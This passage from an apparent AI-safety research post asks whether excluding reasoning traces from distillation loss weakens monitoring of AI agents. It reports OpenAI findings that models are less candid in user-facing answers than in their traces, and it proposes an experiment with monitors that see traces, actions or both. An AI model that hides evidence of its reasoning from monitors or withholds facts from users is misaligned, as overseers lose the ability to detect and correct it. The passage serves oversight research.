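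These papers are evidence against the claim that training on traces always harms monitoring. They are weaker evidence for including the trace in an ordinary distillation loss, because a teacher's traces were usually chosen for leading to correct answers rather than for being informative.

### When explanations move into the visible prose

Trace exclusion may also change where a monitor should look. In the office tasks, the student trained with a blind teacher wrote much shorter traces and much more visible prose than the student trained with standard distillation. Zhang and colleagues did not run a monitor on either student, so any effect on monitoring is an inference.

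A monitor that reads only traces would probably do worse with the blind teacher's student, but one that reads everything might lose little. The blind teacher's student writes 365 tokens of explanation per turn across its trace and prose, compared with 546 for the standard student, and much of the extra text was padding. If the agent needs to work something out in words before it acts, those words have to appear in either the trace or the prose, and a monitor can read both equally easily.

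The move could even help customers who cannot see an agent's traces, because they could check the explanations in its visible prose.

The main concern is that models may be less candid in text meant for users. OpenAI tested this indirectly by asking models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy". A monitor improved more when it could read the traces the models wrote before replying than when it could read only the replies. OpenAI concluded that models are not forthcoming in their answers to users but reveal more in their traces. If reasoning moves into the text meant for users, models may become less candid in their reasoning too.

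Distillation may strengthen those habits if the teacher shares them, because the loss applies directly to the prose and the student's shorter trace leaves less room for other content. If the teacher explains its actions openly, the student's longer prose could instead be a good source of evidence.

OpenAI's existing tests could show whether excluding the trace from the loss moves evidence out of the trace or loses it. In these tests, a monitor can see only the traces, only the actions and answers, or everything. A researcher could run all three versions on a student trained with standard distillation and on one trained with its trace excluded. If the monitor did worse on the second student when it saw only the traces, but equally well when it saw everything, the evidence would have moved to the actions and answers. If it did worse even when it saw everything, some of the evidence would have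 been lost.
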